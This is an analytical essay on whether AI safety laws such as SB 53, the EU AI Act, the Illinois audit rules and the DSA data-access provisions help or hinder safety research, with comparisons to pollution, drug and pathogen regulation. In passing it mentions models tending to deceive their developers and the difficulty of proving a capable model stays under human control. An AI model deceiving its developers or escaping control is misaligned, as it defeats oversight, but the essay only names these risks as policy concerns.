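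SB 53 may even encourage weaker promises. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. A company that firmly promises outside tests takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by saying only that it "may" use them. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. But SB 53 can't be the only cause of vague language, because many companies were already using it when their frameworks were entirely voluntary.

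### Enforcement in 2026

There is no well-documented case of California penalizing a developer under SB 53 in the law's first year. This could mean developers complied, the attorney general didn't investigate, or the duties were too vague to enforce. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who notices a missing safety report can complain but can't sue the company.

California's penalties are also small. A company with worldwide revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act, but at most $1 million per violation in California. For such a company, bad publicity from a California lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

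The EU has much stronger tools. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Even an investigation opened that day would have been only four months old in early December. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported that the office was expected to begin with problems common to all the developers, such as safety and security.

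The AI Office has held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with companies since 2025, and they are its first choice for checking compliance. These talks could have improved safety work well before any fine was possible. Their effect is hard for outsiders to study, because a company that changes a test after talking to the office doesn't have to say why.

Staffing may limit what the office can do. According to Lawfare, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

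The EU also acted against an AI product under the Digital Services Act, an older law that covers online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. If xAI's safeguards have improved since then, this investigation may be another reason.

### Have the laws harmed safety work?

Compliance takes staff time. Once the New York and Illinois laws are in force, a large developer may have to send summaries about its internal models to three states every three months, or 12 filings a year. The states' wording is similar enough that a company can reuse much of the text. But the people who understand a model's risks well enough to write these summaries are often the people who test it, so they may have less time for research. Developers don't have to report how many hours they spend on compliance,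 so the total is hard to estimate.

In the most visible delays of 2026, Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview, an export-control order took Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI paused training after its own controls failed. SB 53 required none of these. Companies have also held AI products back from Europe, though often because of laws not specific to AI. In 2024 Apple blamed EU competition rules for delaying its AI features there, and Meta delayed its AI assistant after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its training plans.

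Audit rules could also hurt the small groups that examine AI companies. CSIS warns that placing legal duties on evaluators may discourage independent researchers. Illinois requires auditors to have expertise in frontier-model safety, which few organizations have. If those organizations spend 2028 checking whether companies followed their own written policies, they will have less time to look for dangers those policies don't cover. But steady income from audits could let them hire and train more people, which might make up for the lost time after a few years.

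### Would comparing countries help?

Comparing the number of safety papers or new research jobs in regulated and unregulated countries would not isolate the effect of law. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher in London works in a country without an AI law, but the company must follow the EU's rules. Many papers also have authors in several countries.

Funding would distort the comparison too, because Coefficient Giving, which is backed by a wealthy couple, and the Alignment Project, a British government grant program, have paid for so much recent research. A simple count might make safety research appear to do better without a national law, when the real cause was this funding.

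The Illinois audits may provide better evidence. They begin on a known date and apply only to companies above fixed revenue and computing thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks just before SB 53 took effect, so researchers could score the same companies again in 2027 and 2028. If the companies facing an audit rewrote the promises in their frameworks shortly before the audits, and the others didn't, the law would be a likely cause. The new scores would also show whether the promises had become more precise or easier to keep.

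## How did binding rules affect research in other fields?

The Illinois audits won't produce evidence for at least a year, but governments have regulated pollution, drugs and dangerous pathogens for decades, and access to social media data since 2023. The effect on research depended largely on who had to comply. American drug law requires companies to produce evidence about their products, which creates research even if it makes new products slower and more expensive to develop. American pathogen law restricts the scientists who do the research, which makes each study more expensive even if the restriction is justified.

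### Pollution rules and industrial research

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter suggested that strict environmental rules could make companies more innovative. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They used each industry's spending on pollution control as a measure of how strict its rules were, and estimated this equation:

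log(R&D) = β₁ log(value added) + β₂ log(government R&D) + β₃ log(pollution-control spending a year earlier) + industry effect + year effect

Here β₃ is the percentage change in an industry's research spending that goes with a 1% increase in its compliance spending. It was about 0.15, so an industry whose compliance costs rose by 10% spent about 1.5% more on research the next year. Without the industry effect, β₃ was negative, because high-tech industries do a lot of research and have relatively little pollution to control. The industry effect removes that permanent difference by comparing each industry with itself over time.

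Despite the extra spending, Jaffe and Palmer found no detectable link between compliance costs and successful patent applications. But they counted patents of every kind, so they could have missed a rise in pollution-control inventions. In 2003 Smita Brunnermeier and Mark Cohen counted only environmental patents in American manufacturing and found that these rose with compliance spending. More frequent inspections under existing rules had no additional effect. The rules seem to have drawn research toward the regulated problem without making industries more inventive overall.

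Compliance spending is an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, since a company may spend a lot simply because it responded badly. The effect also varied widely across industries. It was clearly positive in a third of the 24 industries, whether Jaffe and Palmer used one year of past compliance spending or a five-year average, but clearly negative in fabricated metals.

A law that made AI developers reach a safety target would probably increase research on how to reach it. Existing AI laws create much less demand for such research. Emissions rules required factories to cut their emissions, while a developer can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing weak tests. Emissions are also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive its developer. If a law named a particular test, companies might focus their research on passing it.

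Jaffe and Palmer note that the supply of researchers grows slowly, so extra research in one place may reduce research elsewhere. A safety law could lead AI developers to hire people away from the universities and nonprofits that now examine them. Jaffe and Palmer also cite an older argument that companies may avoid inventing better pollution controls if they expect regulators to tighten the standard in response. An AI developer that invents an expensive safety test has the same reason to keep quiet about it.

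### Did proof of effectiveness cost patients new drugs?

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In a controlled trial, some patients get the drug while others get a placebo or an existing treatment. Doctors had run such trials before 1962, including a British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in the 1940s, but many drugs had reached the market without one.

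The amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed more than 3,400 of them and by 1984 had found over 1,000 ineffective. Companies had been selling these products for years, and no one had sufficient reason to pay for a proper test. The law was only partly responsible for the growth of controlled trials, since medical researchers were already adopting them, but it made them a condition of selling a new drug.

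The rules led to fewer new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active substance that no company has sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never reached the market than they saved on ineffective ones, and that the net effect was as bad for consumers as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

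Drugs also became far more expensive to develop. The Cato Institute puts the cost of a new drug in 1976 at about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. General inflation alone would have less than doubled the cost. Development times rose from a couple of years to most of a decade.

Policymakers gave evaluations like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an essay on the Cato Institute's website. There is good reason to doubt the size of his estimate, because the number of new drugs per research dollar also fell in Britain during the 1960s, before British law required proof of effectiveness. It fell less steeply there than in the United States, so the amendments probably caused only part of the American decline.

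Valuing the missing drugs is another problem. Peltzman relied on consumer demand, supplemented by expert evaluations. But demand is a poor guide to a drug's value if patients and doctors can't tell whether it works, which is the problem the law was meant to address. The full value of the trials is also hard to include in the calculation, because their results help doctors choose among treatments for decades.

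None of the American AI laws makes evidence of safety a condition of sale in this way. A law that did would give developers a very strong reason to pay for safety research, but an AI regulator would lack some of a drug regulator's advantages. A drug stays the same after its trial, while developers update and replace their models every few months. Congress could also demand controlled trials because doctors and statisticians had already worked out how to run them. Nobody has an equivalent method for proving that a very capable model will stay under human control, and a law that required proof too early might entrench a bad test.

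Peltzman's result applies only partly to AI. It suggests that approval rules can keep useful products off the market and the public may not notice, because nobody sees the drugs that companies never developed. But the 1962 amendments mainly protected buyers from wasting money on products that didn't work, and most people can judge whether a chatbot is useful to them. Frontier-safety laws are meant to prevent accidents that could kill people who have never used the model. They are more like the 1938 safety requirement, which Peltzman did not evaluate.

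### Dangerous pathogens and the price of a paper

In 1996 the US Congress ordered a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could threaten public health. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could have access to select agents, and an act of 2002 further strengthened oversight. *Pathogen Security* recounts how the scientists Casadevall and Relman later warned that such rules could leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and treatments.

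In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for this effect in published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They compared the number of papers with the available research funding before and after the rules tightened, and did the same for an organism the rules didn't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Change |
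| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| Unregulated comparison | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Something other than the rules must have reduced output for the comparison organism. If the regulated research had lost the same share of its output, anthrax research would still have produced about 11 papers per $1 million and Ebola research about nine. Their actual output was considerably lower.

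The rules may not explain all of this gap either. Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the Bush administration increased funding for research on these pathogens at the same time. A sudden rise in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because laboratories have to build facilities and train people before they publish. Some of the money may also have gone into vaccines and drugs, and paper counts are a poor measure of that work.

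Dias and colleagues found that the field as a whole grew after 2002, with more papers, more researchers, a faster inflow of new authors and more organizations working together. The government had made the research more expensive but also paid for a lot more of it. The rules may therefore have harmed the research even though the total number of papers grew, but the number of papers per dollar doesn't show that they stopped it.

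Like the pathogen rules, the export-control directive of June 2026 controlled who could use something dangerous. Future rules on securing model weights could have a broader effect. If every white-box study needed background checks, a secure room and a record of each person's access, well-funded groups could probably manage, but a university team of three might give up. There is a reason for such precautions, since a thief can copy stolen weights without limit and the developer can't get them back.

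A scientist can't do laboratory experiments on Ebola without a sample, but a researcher can study an AI model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A law could therefore strictly limit who holds the weights but let many more people examine the model remotely. It wouldn't secure open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so restricting researchers' use of those models would hinder research with very little benefit.

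Congress could cover pathogen researchers' costs of complying with its rules. But much of the money for outside AI safety research comes from a few private donors, who have no obligation to cover such costs.

### A legal right to platform data

Social media companies used to give researchers access to data voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's mental health.

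Since 2023, researchers have been able to request public data, such as posts and likes, under the EU's Digital Services Act. They apply directly to the platform, so an unwilling company can easily obstruct them. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for doing this. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. Yet anyone could buy equivalent access from X for $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

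Researchers can also sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it sued too late. In July the Commission accepted X's promises of free access and faster decisions. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the promises will last and notes that the new vetting process remains undisclosed.

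The route to non-public data opened in October 2025 and is closer to what AI safety researchers need. It covers internal information, such as the results of a platform's experiments on its own users. A researcher applies to a national regulator, but the decision is made by the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for most large platforms. If that regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can then ask for changes, go to mediation or challenge the request in court, according to Mondaq.

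Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by September 16, almost 11 months after the route opened. The latter figure comes from *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes published that day on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

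*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one rejected application. The two researchers and a colleague applied on the first possible day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, on February 19, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts. The team hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. They also hadn't said enough about their commercial independence, data security, need for the data or plans for publication.

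Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and they admit that they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible, but it favors large universities that have such staff to spare.

Even with better paperwork, researchers have to justify requests for data that they may not know exists. Platforms must publish catalogs of their data, but Weller found these superficial. A Commission official said in November that the platforms also produce the data about their own risks, so researchers have to check it against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents (Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*).

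The act now applies directly to an AI product. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that on August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first such decision about a chatbot. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Researchers could then request internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT affects teenagers.

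The act will help much less with research on catastrophic risk. Its threshold depends on the number of users, so it would not cover a powerful model that only a few partners can use, as with Mythos 5. Decisions are also too slow for testing before a release. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, and some developers release several models in that time. An AI law could avoid part of this delay by vetting research groups in advance, so the regulator would only have to judge the particular request when a new model arrives.

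### Who ends up doing the work?

The burden of a rule can fall mostly on people other than its official target. Article 40 places its duty on platforms, but in the first year of the route for requesting non-public data, researchers wrote detailed applications and received none. The June export-control letter was addressed to Anthropic, but foreign researchers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

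A single law can both require companies to produce evidence and restrict researchers. The 1962 drug amendments required companies to run trials, but they also increased the FDA's control over experiments on people, so an academic doctor generally needs its permission to test an unapproved drug. That control protects patients, but an AI law could restrict testers in a similar way with much less justification. The FRONTIER Act avoids this through its exception for outside evaluation.

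Security rules are the most likely to conflict with research access. According to Bruns, large platforms resisted Article 40 by arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although the platforms regularly sold such data themselves. AI developers have a better case for keeping their weights secret, but a strict security law could give them an excuse to turn away researchers they would rather avoid. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to let approved researchers work on the developers' own secure systems.
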